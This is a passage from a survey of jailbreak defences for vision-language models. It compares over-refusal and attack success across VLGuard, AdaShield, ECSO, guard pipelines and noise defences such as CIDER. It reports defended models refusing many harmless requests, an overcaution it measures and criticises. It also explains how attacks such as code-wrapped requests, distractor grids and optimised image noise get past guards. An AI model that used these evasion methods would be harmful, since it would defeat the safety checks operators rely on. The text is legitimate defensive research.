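Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) also measured over-refusal in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, after training LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard themselves. One of their tests combines harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench with harmless ones from another source. The other, MOSSBench, contains harmless requests that look dangerous and a contrasting set of clearly harmful ones. The table gives over-refusal rates in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the XSTest figures from Zong and colleagues for comparison.

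| Training data | Harmless requests from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard alone | XSTest | 8.8 | 58.4 |
| VLGuard alone | MM-SafetyBench test | 2 | 91 |
| VLGuard alone | MOSSBench | 3 | 79 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | XSTest | 8.8 | 19.2 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | MM-SafetyBench test | 2 | 57 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | MOSSBench | 3 | 42 |

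The ordinary examples help in every setting, but the retrained model still refuses about half of the harmless requests that include pictures. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) reports much lower refusal rates on four vision-language models, 8–13% for VLGuard and 24–31% for AdaShield. Over-refusal rates evidently depend on which harmless requests are tested as much as attack success rates depend on which attack is used.

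*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that VLGuard's list of refusal phrases includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can occur in helpful answers. Refusal rates measured with that list are therefore upper bounds. This scoring error can't explain a rise from 2% to 91%, since Long and colleagues scored the model with the same method before and after training.

Studies also disagree about whether safety fine-tuning makes a model less helpful. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to safe instructions about harmless pictures with reference answers, and the model won about 19% of the comparisons both before and after post-hoc training. Guo and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4o, as the judge on the same kind of test item and found a marked drop. In a small human evaluation by Zong and colleagues, with 30 items of each kind, raters had no clear preference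 between the old and new answers. The disagreement remains unresolved. All of these pictures come from the collection VLGuard was built on, which should favour a model trained on VLGuard.

### Measuring a shift in refusals

A defence can stop attacks by making the model more inclined to refuse everything, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Long and colleagues call the first mechanism safety shift and the second harmfulness discrimination. To measure them, they showed LLaVA-1.5-13B a request, told it to choose between complying and refusing, and measured the probability it assigned to refusing. They did this twice, swapping the option labels the second time, and averaged the results, because models can favour one label regardless of its meaning.

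Let p(x) be this refusal probability for request x without a defence, and p(x; δ) the probability with defence δ. The mean shift is

mean shift = E[p(x; δ)] − E[p(x)]

where E is the average over a set of requests. Long and colleagues calculate it once for the harmful set and once for the harmless set. The second measure compares the two sets with each other. If P is the distribution of refusal probabilities in a set, and P^δ the same distribution with the defence, then

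distance change = Dist(P^δ_harmless, P^δ_harmful) − Dist(P_harmless, P_harmful)

Dist can be any measure of how far apart two distributions are. One option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they don't overlap.

Here is an invented example with two harmful and two harmless requests. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as a refusal.

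| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Mean shift, harmful | Mean shift, harmless | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4 | – | – | 0.5 |
| Defence A | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Defence B | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Both defences make the model refuse both harmful requests, so they would score the same on a test that used only attacks. But defence A also makes the model refuse one of the harmless requests. Defence A has a distance change of zero, because the two sets overlap as much as before, and is a pure safety shift. Defence B has a distance change of +0.5.

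A safety shift can still do better than refusing at random. Without a defence, the model in the example refuses half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Random refusal that turned away half of the harmless requests would raise refusals of harmful ones to only 75%, while defence A raises them to 100%. Defence A uses the model's existing separation between harmful and harmless requests and only lowers the threshold for refusing.

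The distance is unsigned, so it would also grow if a defence made the model refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. It therefore means little without the two mean shifts.

### Twenty-eight defences on LLaVA-1.5

The study covers 28 defences, of which 13 are single methods and 15 are combinations. By the two measures, warning prompts and changes to how the model is trained or chooses its words mostly produced a safety shift. Methods that rewrite the request, for example by adding a caption of the picture or a statement of what the user wants, mostly produced harmfulness discrimination. Random changes to the picture or text did little, as expected when the attacks contain no optimised noise. Long and colleagues saw the same division in three newer vision-language models and, with XSTest, in a text model.

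They then let LLaVA-1.5 answer normally and counted refusals using a list of phrases. The table shows some of their results for the 7B model, as percentages of requests refused. The MM-SafetyBench test had 634 harmful and 450 harmless requests, and MOSSBench had 196 harmful and 240 harmless ones.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench, harmful | MM-SafetyBench, harmless | MOSSBench, harmful | MOSSBench, harmless |
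|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| AdaShield's fixed prompt | 12 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Prompt with six example exchanges | 15 | 3 | 37 | 5 |
| Safety fine-tuning (SPA-VL data) | 20 | 5 | 50 | 12 |
| Caption added | 9 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| User's intention added | 7 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Caption replaces the picture | 16 | 5 | 34 | 6 |
| Part of the picture masked | 7 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Example exchanges and fine-tuning | 60 | 10 | 65 | 23 |
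| AdaShield's prompt and user's intention | 36 | 3 | 51 | 14 |
| AdaShield's prompt, caption replaces the picture | 96 | 75 | 93 | 84 |

No single method in the table makes the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmful MM-SafetyBench requests. The fine-tuning row uses ordinary examples together with SPA-VL, a dataset whose answers read more like discussions of safety than flat refusals. After fine-tuning on VLGuard with the same kind of ordinary examples, the model refused 97% of the harmful requests. It also refused 57% of the harmless requests in the earlier table.

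Comparison with random refusal suggests that adding ordinary examples to VLGuard helped it tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. VLGuard alone stopped 100% of the harmful requests with an over-refusal rate of 91%, but random refusal at that rate would stop about 91%. With ordinary examples, VLGuard's over-refusal rate was still high at 57%, but it stopped 97% of the harmful requests, compared with about 59% for random refusal at the same rate.

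The results for rewriting depend on the model. On the 7B model, adding a caption or the user's intention slightly raised refusals of harmful MOSSBench requests and slightly lowered refusals of harmless ones, as expected if rewriting helps the model tell them apart. On the 13B model, stating the intention lowered refusals of harmful requests from 30% to 26% and of harmless ones from 4% to 3%. Adding a caption lowered refusals of harmful requests to 27% and raised refusals of harmless ones to 6%. These differences amount to a few requests and may be due to chance, but they don't support the claim that rewriting helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

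One reason may be that the two-option test doesn't predict normal answers very well. Across defences, the rank correlation between refusals of harmful requests in the two settings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that the defences ranked in the same order in both. The model also refused more often when it had to choose between two options than when it responded normally. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the refusal probability as a measure of the model's internal preference.

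The 7B model refused the most harmful requests when given AdaShield's prompt and a caption in place of the picture, but it also refused at least three quarters of the harmless ones. Of the other combinations, example exchanges with fine-tuning, both safety-shift methods, gave the largest gain. The model refused 15% of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests with the example exchanges alone, 20% with fine-tuning alone and 60% with both. Using both raised the over-refusal rate moderately on that test, to 10%. On MOSSBench the rate rose to 23%, and on the 13B model to 30%.

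Combining a safety shift with rewriting was meant to give a better balance, and on MM-SafetyBench it did as long as the model still received the picture. Adding the user's intention to AdaShield's prompt tripled refusals of harmful requests, from 12% to 36%, without more refusals of harmless ones. On MOSSBench, the same addition raised refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 51% and of harmless ones from 4% to 14%. Fine-tuning alone had almost the same result there (50% and 12%). The advantage of mixing mechanisms thus largely disappears on the harmless requests that are hardest to recognise as harmless. (Readers who look up the paper should know that it calls combinations within one mechanism "inter-mechanism" and combinations across the two "intra-mechanism", the reverse of normal usage.)

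### One prompt, three results

AdaShield's fixed prompt did much worse in this study than in its developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues reported that the prompt reduced the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 75.75% to 24.43%. Long and colleagues found that the same model with nearly the same prompt refused only 18% of harmful requests, up from 10%, which is an attack success rate of 82% by the same kind of scoring. Weng and colleagues, using a stricter definition of a successful attack, measured a drop from 27% to 1.5% on LLaVA-1.5.

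The position of the prompt is one possible cause. Wang and colleagues put the warning next to the user's instruction, while Long and colleagues put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. These instructions may have little effect on an older model. The samples also differ, because Long and colleagues used only the pictures that combine a generated scene with printed words. None of the three studies varies one of these factors alone, so the size of each effect is unknown.

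### Newer models

Models have become much better at following instructions since LLaVA-1.5 was released in 2023, so a warning prompt should now prevent more harmful answers but also cause more unnecessary refusals. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested AdaShield on Qwen3-VL-8B against attacks that put examples of harmful answers into the prompt before the request. Across three sets of requests, AdaShield cut the attacks' success rate by between a quarter and just over a third, for example from 57.65% to 36.38%. The model's average score on standard benchmarks fell only from 72.1 to 70.8.

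A defence that causes only a small loss on standard benchmarks can still make a model refuse many harmless prompts. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave harmless prompts to several newer models with AdaShield or a similar defence. Refusals increased by more than 80% on five of them, including the 8B and 235B versions of Qwen3-VL. Prompting the models to check their own answers and revise them only if they found harm hardly changed the refusals, but gave the weakest protection. The two studies are compatible if the standard benchmarks consist mostly of questions that no defence would treat as an attack.

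Better instruction-following can't be the only factor, since the fixed prompt had already made MiniGPT-v2, a much weaker model, nearly useless in 2024.

Adding an empty picture can also make newer models refuse more, even without a defence. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured refusals of 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful typed requests, with and without an empty picture. With the picture, Gemma-3-12B refused 15.6% of the harmless requests instead of 4.5%, and 92.5% of the harmful ones instead of 76.9%. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the harmless requests instead of 40.0%. A test of a defence on these models has to give the undefended model the same pictures, or refusals caused by the picture will look like an effect of the defence. Padding the request with filler text also raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests, to 29.6%, so a long warning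 prompt may increase refusals partly through its length.

### What a refusal costs

Some over-refusal may be a fair price for safety. Suppose a share h of all requests is harmful, and a defence lowers the rate at which they get an answer by Δa while raising the over-refusal rate by Δr. Let H be the damage done by one harmful answer and C the cost of refusing one honest user. The defence is worth having if

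H / C > (1 − h) · Δr / (h · Δa)

When one request in a thousand is harmful, the MM-SafetyBench results for VLGuard with ordinary examples (Δr = 0.55, Δa = 0.91) justify its use only if a harmful answer does more than about 600 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. For the example exchanges with fine-tuning (Δr = 0.08, Δa = 0.54), the figure is about 150. Many people would accept either ratio for help with a weapon, but both are much harder to defend for unqualified financial advice, which MM-SafetyBench also counts as harmful. The calculation treats refusals as a stand-in for safe answers. It also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, though harmless requests in real use are mostly easier than those in MOSSBench.

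A better defence would reduce unnecessary refusals. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* proposes training on threat-related images to give the model a safety-minded character, without the safe and unsafe labels that VLGuard uses. The paper reports the lowest over-refusal rate of the methods compared and little loss of ability, though FigStep attacks succeeded slightly more often than they did with AdaShield. In the same comparison, FigStep attacks still succeeded 8.80% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard. The new method's results come from its own developers, as the first results for VLGuard and AdaShield did.

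Attempts to correct the balance after the fact have had mixed results. *VSCBench* (2025) tested eleven vision-language models, including ones trained on VLGuard and SPA-VL, and found both too many refusals of safe requests and too few of unsafe ones. Some of the four corrections it tried improved the balance but made the models less useful in general. *VLSU*, a benchmark of 8,187 image-text pairs, tested rewording the instructions. On Gemini 1.5, the new wording reduced refusals of borderline requests that deserved an answer from 62.4% to 10.4%, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%.

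## Turning images into text before screening them

In Long and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 refused more than twice as many harmful requests when a caption replaced the picture. Some defences use this effect. ECSO has the target model answer from a caption so that the model's safety training for text applies. Other designs turn the picture into text for a guard model that can't read pictures. The guard also screens text from harmless pictures, so the conversion can raise the over-refusal rate as well as the number of attacks stopped.

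### ECSO: answering again from a caption

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, developed ECSO from two observations about vision-language models. First, they tested five models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, but all five gave harmless answers nearly every time without them. Second, models could recognise harmful answers they had written. Given 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, that model and one other classified more than 95% correctly, even with the picture present.

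ECSO works in four steps:

1. The target model answers the request as usual.
2. The same model receives the request, the picture and its own answer, and classifies the answer as harmful or not. If it finds no harm, the user gets the answer unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption of the picture. The prompt for this step includes the user's question, so that the caption covers the relevant details.
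4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the picture, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Gou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight of the 13 topics in MM-SafetyBench, leaving out five on which even text-only models did poorly. When the pictures contained harmful words, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from 48.1% to 90.3%. When they combined the words with a generated scene, the share rose from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper prints undefended averages of 31.7% and 32.1%, but these match neither its rates for the eight topics nor its stated gains of 42.2 and 37.6 points.)

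Gou and colleagues credit the gain mainly to removing the picture, but their own test on VLSafe suggests that this contributed only a small part. With ECSO, 91.8% of LLaVA's answers were harmless. When the researchers left the picture in beside the caption at the last step, 85.6% were still harmless, compared with about 20% for the undefended model. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the rest of the procedure, which includes a kind of warning prompt. The researchers suggest that the instruction to be harmless explains why ECSO did better on MM-SafetyBench than the same model given the requests as plain text (81.9%). Keeping the picture reduced the share of harmless answers more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

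On three standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the five models' scores hardly changed, and the models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers to harmless requests. When this happens, the user still gets an answer, but it is based on a caption. As with AdaShield, however, everyday questions about pictures are an easy test of over-refusal.

If the check in step 2 misses a harmful answer, steps 3 and 4 never run. In the tests on GPT-4o, ECSO halved MML's success rate but barely changed FigStep's. Either GPT-4o failed to flag its FigStep answers or its second answers were harmful too, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

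### Giving the text to a guard model

Guo and colleagues considered vision-language models unreliable safeguards, so they chose not to rely on one to check for harm. In their design, a text-only language model reads the typed request, with or without a caption from a vision-language model. If the text-only model refuses, the system rejects the request. Otherwise, the target model answers.

Adding the caption had mixed results. On MM-SafetyBench pictures containing text, it cut the share of harmful requests that got past Llama 3.1 8B from 77.7% to 38.3%, but the share for the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 87%. For Qwen2.5, the share apparently rose from 11.1% to 79.9% on harmful questions about VLGuard's harmless pictures, but Guo and colleagues read the responses and found that the model had often refused in words that weren't on their list of refusal phrases.

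Since captions and transcripts leave an encoded request in code, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, built a defence that also tries to decode it:

1. Transcription: the target model copies all the text in the picture and describes anything else in one sentence.
2. Decoding: the same model restates in one or two plain sentences what the typed text and transcript ask for, without answering.
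3. Screening: a guard model classifies the restatement.
4. Re-screening (optional): the guard also classifies the typed text and transcript in their original wording.

If t is the typed text and ρ the transcript, the guard G sees

r = t + ρ,  d = decode(r)

and the system blocks the request if G flags d or, with re-screening, if it flags either d or r. If the request passes, the target model answers the original input, picture included. ECSO's second answer is safer partly because the model no longer sees the picture. This design has no such protection, so everything depends on the guard's verdict.

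### Eleven attacks, five guards and two target models

Zhang and colleagues ran each of eleven attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. Five rewrite the typed text as set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 encoding or a code-completion task. The other six put the request in a picture, using FigStep, a flowchart, faint text, partly covered text, a key phrase shown as an image, or a grid adapted from CS-DJ that spreads the request among harmless distractors. The suite has no optimised-noise attacks, because noise leaves no readable text to recover.

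Four of the five guards (WildGuard, LlamaGuard-3, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard) process only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also processes images. All five screen inputs, so the study doesn't cover output guards. The target models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, are both small open models. Larger or commercial models may behave differently.

The researchers measured over-refusal by presenting 300 requests, once as text and once as pictures, from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Ordinary users would therefore probably see fewer refusals than the study reports. Even without a defence, Qwen2.5-VL refused 25.8% of the requests and InternVL3 refused 59.8%.

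### The effect of each step

A blocked input always produces the same fixed message, so the researchers could count the guards' decisions without a judge. In five of the six image attacks, the typed text is only a harmless placeholder, and the text-only guards blocked none of these requests. The sixth attack leaves part of the request in the typed text, and WildGuard blocked about half of the requests that used it.

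Zhang and colleagues report that transcription raised the blocking rate from 0% to 67–90%, but the grid attack falls below this range. With transcription and decoding, WildGuard blocked only 29% of the grid requests, compared with 67–80% of the requests in the other four attacks that had started at 0%.

To separate the steps, the researchers added a condition in which the target model reworded the transcript without decoding it. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the share of image attacks blocked when Qwen2.5-VL was the target. The last row shows the rise in harmless picture requests blocked when the guard received the transcript.

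| Change | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | LlamaGuard-3 | ThinkGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the guard the transcript | +84 | +80 | +70 | +69 | +17 |
| Rewording the transcript | −51 | −45 | −47 | −43 | −42 |
| Decoding instead of rewording | +27 | +26 | +27 | +27 | +25 |
| Adding re-screening | +26 | +21 | +25 | +23 | +21 |
| Harmless requests, with the transcript | +69 | +70 | +9 | +26 | +28 |

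GuardReasoner-VL gained much less from the transcript than the other guards did, as expected for a guard that already takes the image as input. This supports the view that transcription works mainly by giving a guard access to the request, not by making the guard stricter.

Decoding undid part of the gain from transcription. WildGuard blocked 92% of the image attacks when it read the raw transcript, about 69% when it read the decoded request and 42% when it read a reworded version. This is likely in part because the transcript kept more of the original request's content words, about 80%, compared with 40% after decoding and 25% after rewording. Re-screening restores the lost protection by giving the guard the original wording again. Zhang and colleagues could separate these effects only on Qwen2.5-VL, because InternVL3 tended to copy the transcript even when told to reword it. The effect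 of transcription was nearly the same on both models.

Decoding is more useful when the typed text is encoded. It raised the share of set-theory requests that WildGuard blocked from 54% to 92%, and the share of formal-logic requests from 29% to 83%. It also makes some harmless requests sound less alarming. With decoding, WildGuard's over-refusal rate for harmless pictures fell from 76% to 57%.

Transcribing images led both guards to block many more attacks, but the increase in blocked harmless requests depended heavily on the guard. LlamaGuard-3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the attacks and 9 points more of the harmless requests, while WildGuard blocked 84 points more of the attacks and 69 points more of the harmless requests. WildGuard already blocked too many typed requests before it received any transcripts, and transcription extended this problem to requests in pictures. On its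 own, it blocked 79% of harmless typed requests but only 17% of those in pictures, which it couldn't read.

### Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds

These blocking rates describe one attack at a time or an average, but an attacker can try several methods on the same request. The best-of-suite success rate allows for this. If S is a fixed set of attacks and yᵢ(A) is the answer to request xᵢ under attack A, then

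best-of-suite rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over A in S of J(A(xᵢ), yᵢ(A))

where J is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 as soon as one attack succeeds, and further successes on the same request add nothing. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from AutoAttack, an earlier suite for testing neural networks against worst-case inputs.

Here is an invented example with ten harmful requests and four attacks.

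| Attack | Requests on which it succeeds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 20% |
| B | 3, 4 | 20% |
| C | 4, 5 | 20% |
| D | 6, 7 | 20% |
| Best of suite | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% |

The average success rate is 20%, but an attacker who can try all four methods gets harmful answers to seven of the ten requests, a best-of-suite rate of 70%. If every attack succeeded on the same two requests, the best-of-suite rate would also be 20%. This rate is always at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of all the rates.

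In the study, with a guard alone on Qwen2.5-VL, the average attack succeeded 17–20% of the time, while the best-of-suite rate was about four times as high, at 66–84% depending on the guard. The gap can widen as a defence improves, because stopping most attacks barely lowers the best-of-suite rate if the remaining attacks succeed on different requests. With transcription and decoding, the average attack succeeded against Qwen3Guard 10% of the time, and the best-of-suite rate was 68%.

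With WildGuard, transcription and decoding, the best-of-suite rate was 68%. The code attack had the highest individual rate at 46%, so the other attacks succeeded on a further 22 of the 100 requests. If the eleven attacks had succeeded independently, their individual rates would imply a best-of-suite rate of about 76%. The lower measured rate means that the attacks overlapped somewhat, probably because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

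ECSO also looks much weaker by this measure. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average attack succeeded only 23% of the time against it, but its best-of-suite rate was 86%, barely below the 89% without a defence. On InternVL3, the best-of-suite rate was 95% with ECSO and 94% without a defence. Part of the reason is that five of the attacks contain no picture, and ECSO does not act on text-only requests. The code attack succeeded 59% of the time on undefended Qwen2.5-VL, so even a perfect defence against image attacks could not have brought the best-of-suite rate much below 59%. These results show that ECSO is inadequate as the only defence, but they do not show how well it handles pictures.

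### Why code and grids get through

After transcription and decoding, most of the remaining successes came from two attacks, the code-completion task and the grid.

The code attack stores the harmful request as data inside a program and asks the target model to complete the program. Transcription can't help, because the guard already receives all the text. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain language, but only 43.4% of the same requests wrapped in code. Decoding doesn't fix this, because the restatement tends to describe the program and omit the request contained in its data. The guard therefore sees only a harmless programming task, while the target model reconstructs the request as it completes the code.

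LlamaGuard-3 was the exception, as it blocked 94% of the code-wrapped requests in their raw form. This was partly because of the format, since putting harmless requests in the same wrapper raised the share it blocked from 10% to 61%. Decoding removed the format, and LlamaGuard-3's blocking rate for the code attack on Qwen2.5-VL fell to 21%. As a result, transcription and decoding raised its best-of-suite rate from 66% to 78%. With transcription alone, the rate was 58%.

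They had expected decoding to remove a warning sign for WildGuard too, and an early version of the test seemed to confirm this. But after they corrected their implementation of the attack, decoding hardly changed WildGuard's blocking rate for code (28% before, 27% after), so they withdrew the explanation for that guard.

With the grid attack, the failure occurs when the target model condenses the transcript into one or two sentences, which often loses the harmful part. The transcript itself usually contains most of the request, with a median of 75% of the original content words, but scattered among unrelated items. WildGuard blocked 29% of the grids after decoding and 84% once it re-screened the transcript, and the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 7%. For code, re-screening gives the guard text it already handled badly, so the improvement depends on how well it recognised the raw code.

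The study's findings on these steps depend heavily on the code attack. With all eleven attacks included, only re-screening significantly improved the best-of-suite rate after correction for multiple tests, and it did so in eight of the ten pairs of guard and target. Without the code attack, re-screening's improvement remained significant in only two of those eight pairs, while transcription with decoding produced significant improvements in nine of the ten. An operator whose service never handles code might therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which step matters.

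### Safety against over-refusal

The table gives the best-of-suite success rate and then the over-refusal rate for each guard on Qwen2.5-VL, in per cent. Without a defence, these rates were 89% and 25.8%.

| Guard | Guard alone | With transcription and decoding | With re-screening as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 / 48.2 | 68 / 62.3 | 43 / 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 / 49.3 | 68 / 62.0 | 50 / 83.2 |
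| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 / 65.2 | 71 / 59.2 | 63 / 84.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66 / 29.0 | 78 / 33.2 | 49 / 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 / 44.3 | 81 / 47.2 | 58 / 61.8 |

Re-screening lowered the best-of-suite rate and raised the over-refusal rate for every guard on both target models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on another 100 HarmBench requests with the same settings, and the best-of-suite rate again fell for every pair of guard and target model. On InternVL3, the full defence left best-of-suite rates of 49–69% and over-refusal rates of 64–91%. Much of this over-refusal came from the target model, which refused most of the harmless requests even without a guard.

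None of the 30 configurations (five guards, two target models and three conditions) had a best-of-suite rate of 40% or lower, whatever its over-refusal rate. The lowest was WildGuard's 43%. LlamaGuard-3 with re-screening reached 49% on Qwen2.5-VL, with 35.5% over-refusal. Improving safety doesn't always mean refusing a large share of harmless requests. For LlamaGuard-3, re-screening cut the best-of-suite rate by 29 points and added only about two points of over-refusal. But roughly half of the harmful requests still got through, which is the harder problem.

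WildGuard's apparent lead over LlamaGuard-3 is also doubtful. With 100 requests, each best-of-suite rate has a margin of error of about 8–10 points. Over three runs of the full defence on Qwen2.5-VL, WildGuard scored 43%, 46% and 51%, while LlamaGuard-3 scored 49% every time. Choosing WildGuard over LlamaGuard-3 would raise over-refusal by about 48 points and might not improve safety.

Comparing the two guards with random blocking makes the difference between them clearer. To reach WildGuard's over-refusal rate of 83.3%, a system would have to block about 77% of inputs at random. An attacker with eleven tries would still get through fairly often. Without a defence, at least one attack succeeded on 89 requests, and an average of 3.3 attacks succeeded on each of these. Random blocking would therefore leave a best-of-suite rate between about 35% and 50%, depending on how those successes were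 distributed. WildGuard's 43% is within that range, so on this measure it may be no better than random blocking. At LlamaGuard-3's over-refusal rate, random blocking would leave at least 80%, far above the guard's actual 49%. The harmless requests are unusually hard, and WildGuard would probably compare better on everyday requests.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether poor settings had caused the trade-off. They tested each guard without transcription and varied its threshold, the level of suspicion at which it blocks a request. With over-refusal limited to 35%, four of the five guards had no usable setting except one that blocked nothing. LlamaGuard-3 could reach a best-of-suite rate of 57%.

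Changing the wording of the transcription and decoding prompts had a larger effect. In a test with WildGuard on nine of the attacks, one new wording lowered the best-of-suite rate from 45% to 28% but raised over-refusal from 63.5% to 78.5%. A decoding model with about ten times as many parameters caught more of the grids but did worse on encoded text. Requiring the guard to flag both versions of the request, instead of either one, removed most of the protection and still left over-refusal above 50%.

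### Adding a defence with different weaknesses

Combining the design with a different kind of defence did improve safety. SemanticSmooth paraphrases the typed request several times, gets an answer to each version and chooses which one to return by majority vote. On undefended Qwen2.5-VL, paraphrasing cut the success rate of the code attack from 59% to 2%, because a summary of a program no longer works as a program. But paraphrasing leaves the picture unchanged, so most image attacks still worked and the grid attack's success rate rose from 34% to 51%. SemanticSmooth's best-of-suite rate on its own was 81%.

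SemanticSmooth's weaknesses are nearly the reverse of those of transcription and screening. Zhang and colleagues ran WildGuard with transcription, decoding and re-screening first, then passed whatever it let through to SemanticSmooth. The combination had a best-of-suite rate of 30%, the lowest in the study. Its over-refusal rate was 84%, about the same as without SemanticSmooth. They tested the combination with only one guard and one target model, and compared it with a baseline from a separate run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

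The combination also requires many more calls to the target model. Transcription and decoding already need about 2.2 times as many as a guard alone, and SemanticSmooth adds five more for every request that passes the guard.

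## Defences against optimised noise in images

Defences that read text out of a picture don't stop optimised noise, as Xu, Qi and colleagues note in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). The attacked picture looks to a person like an ordinary photograph, perhaps with some coloured speckle.

An attack that adds noise to an image may still state the harmful request in text. In the main attack that Xu and colleagues tested, the noise makes the model less likely to refuse, and the user types the harmful question beside the picture. A text guard could block that question without examining the picture. In other attacks, the noise carries the content itself. Jain and colleagues describe inputs that look harmless but whose vectors match an unrelated concept, so a word filter has nothing to catch.

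### Disrupting the noise

A defender can blur or compress an attacked picture, add random noise to it, or purify it with a diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added random noise to pictures before LLaVA-1.5-7B processed them. The attacks tried to spoil the model's captions and answers, not to obtain harmful ones, and brought the undefended model's scores close to zero. With random noise, the model did about as well under attack as models with hardened encoders, and its scores on clean pictures hardly changed. As the researchers added more noise, the vectors of attacked pictures moved closer to those of the originals, with cosine similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.71.

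An attacker who expects this defence can search for changes to an image that work on average over many noisy copies. Random noise still helped against this attack, but Malik and colleagues say the protection does not extend to attackers who know the whole system and fully adapt to it.

Purification also leaves some of the attack in place. Xu and colleagues found that a diffusion denoiser made attacked pictures less similar to the harmful requests, but a significant number of the requests still succeeded.

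UniGuard pairs each picture with a protective text and adds noise to the picture, a pattern of pixel changes optimised to make harmful answers less likely. Its tests on GPT-4o included no noise attacks, so they don't show how well UniGuard counters such attacks on that model.

### CIDER: comparing the picture with the text

CIDER uses denoising to detect an attack instead of relying on it to remove one. It starts from the observation that noise optimised to get harmful answers moves a picture's vector towards the vectors of harmful requests. If t is the vector of the typed text, v that of the picture and v′ that of the denoised picture, CIDER computes

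Δ = cos(t, v) − cos(t, v′)

It denoises the picture in 350 steps and calculates Δ every 50 steps. If Δ exceeds a threshold τ at any check, the system refuses. Otherwise the target model receives the original picture. The similarity alone would be a poor signal because it varies too much between requests.

Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on 800 pairs of harmful requests and noisy pictures, and it detected 79.69% of them. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. If CIDER's misses were unrelated to whether an attack worked, about 12% of the attacks would still have succeeded on each model. MiniGPT-4's 9% is close to that. LLaVA's 0% is much lower, possibly because CIDER calculates its similarities with LLaVA's own encoder and so best detects the noise that works on LLaVA.

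The results held for a second method of computing noise, where CIDER detected 93.87% of the attacks. However, the test's 800 pairs came from only 160 requests, with five noisy pictures for each.

CIDER lowered the models' scores on MM-Vet, the set of ordinary picture tasks, by about 30% overall, even though the researchers had set τ so that 95% of clean pictures would pass. They attribute the loss to CIDER's policy of refusing outright. The way they chose τ may also have contributed, because they paired clean photographs with unrelated harmful requests. Ordinary questions are usually about the picture, and denoising removes some of the detail they refer to, so the similarity can fall even when nobody has attacked the picture.

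A milder version passes the denoised image to the model instead of refusing. It hardly affected MM-Vet scores but gave much weaker protection, which is further evidence that purification alone is not enough.

### JailGuard: comparing answers to altered copies

*JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) makes several altered copies of an input, sends each to the target model and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A harmless question should get similar answers each time. An attack that only just works may fail on some copies, so the model refuses some and complies with others. If the answers differ by more than a threshold, JailGuard treats the input as an attack.

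Zhang and Zhang built 18 ways of altering text and images, and found that the choice of alteration strongly affects which attacks the system detects. By default, the system combines several of them.

JailGuard depends on the target model's tendency to refuse. If the model complies with every copy of the input, the answers agree and JailGuard detects no attack, so models that rarely refuse get the least protection. In Xu and colleagues' tests, JailGuard detected 94% of the noise attacks when it used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, but only 39.5% with LLaVA and 32.25% with InstructBLIP. It also took eight to nine times as long as the model alone, whereas CIDER added about one second per request.

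On three models that already resisted the noise, including GPT-4V, attacks succeeded slightly more often with JailGuard than without it. JailGuard can only add refusals in this set-up, so the increase probably reflects random variation in the models' answers.

### Training against noise

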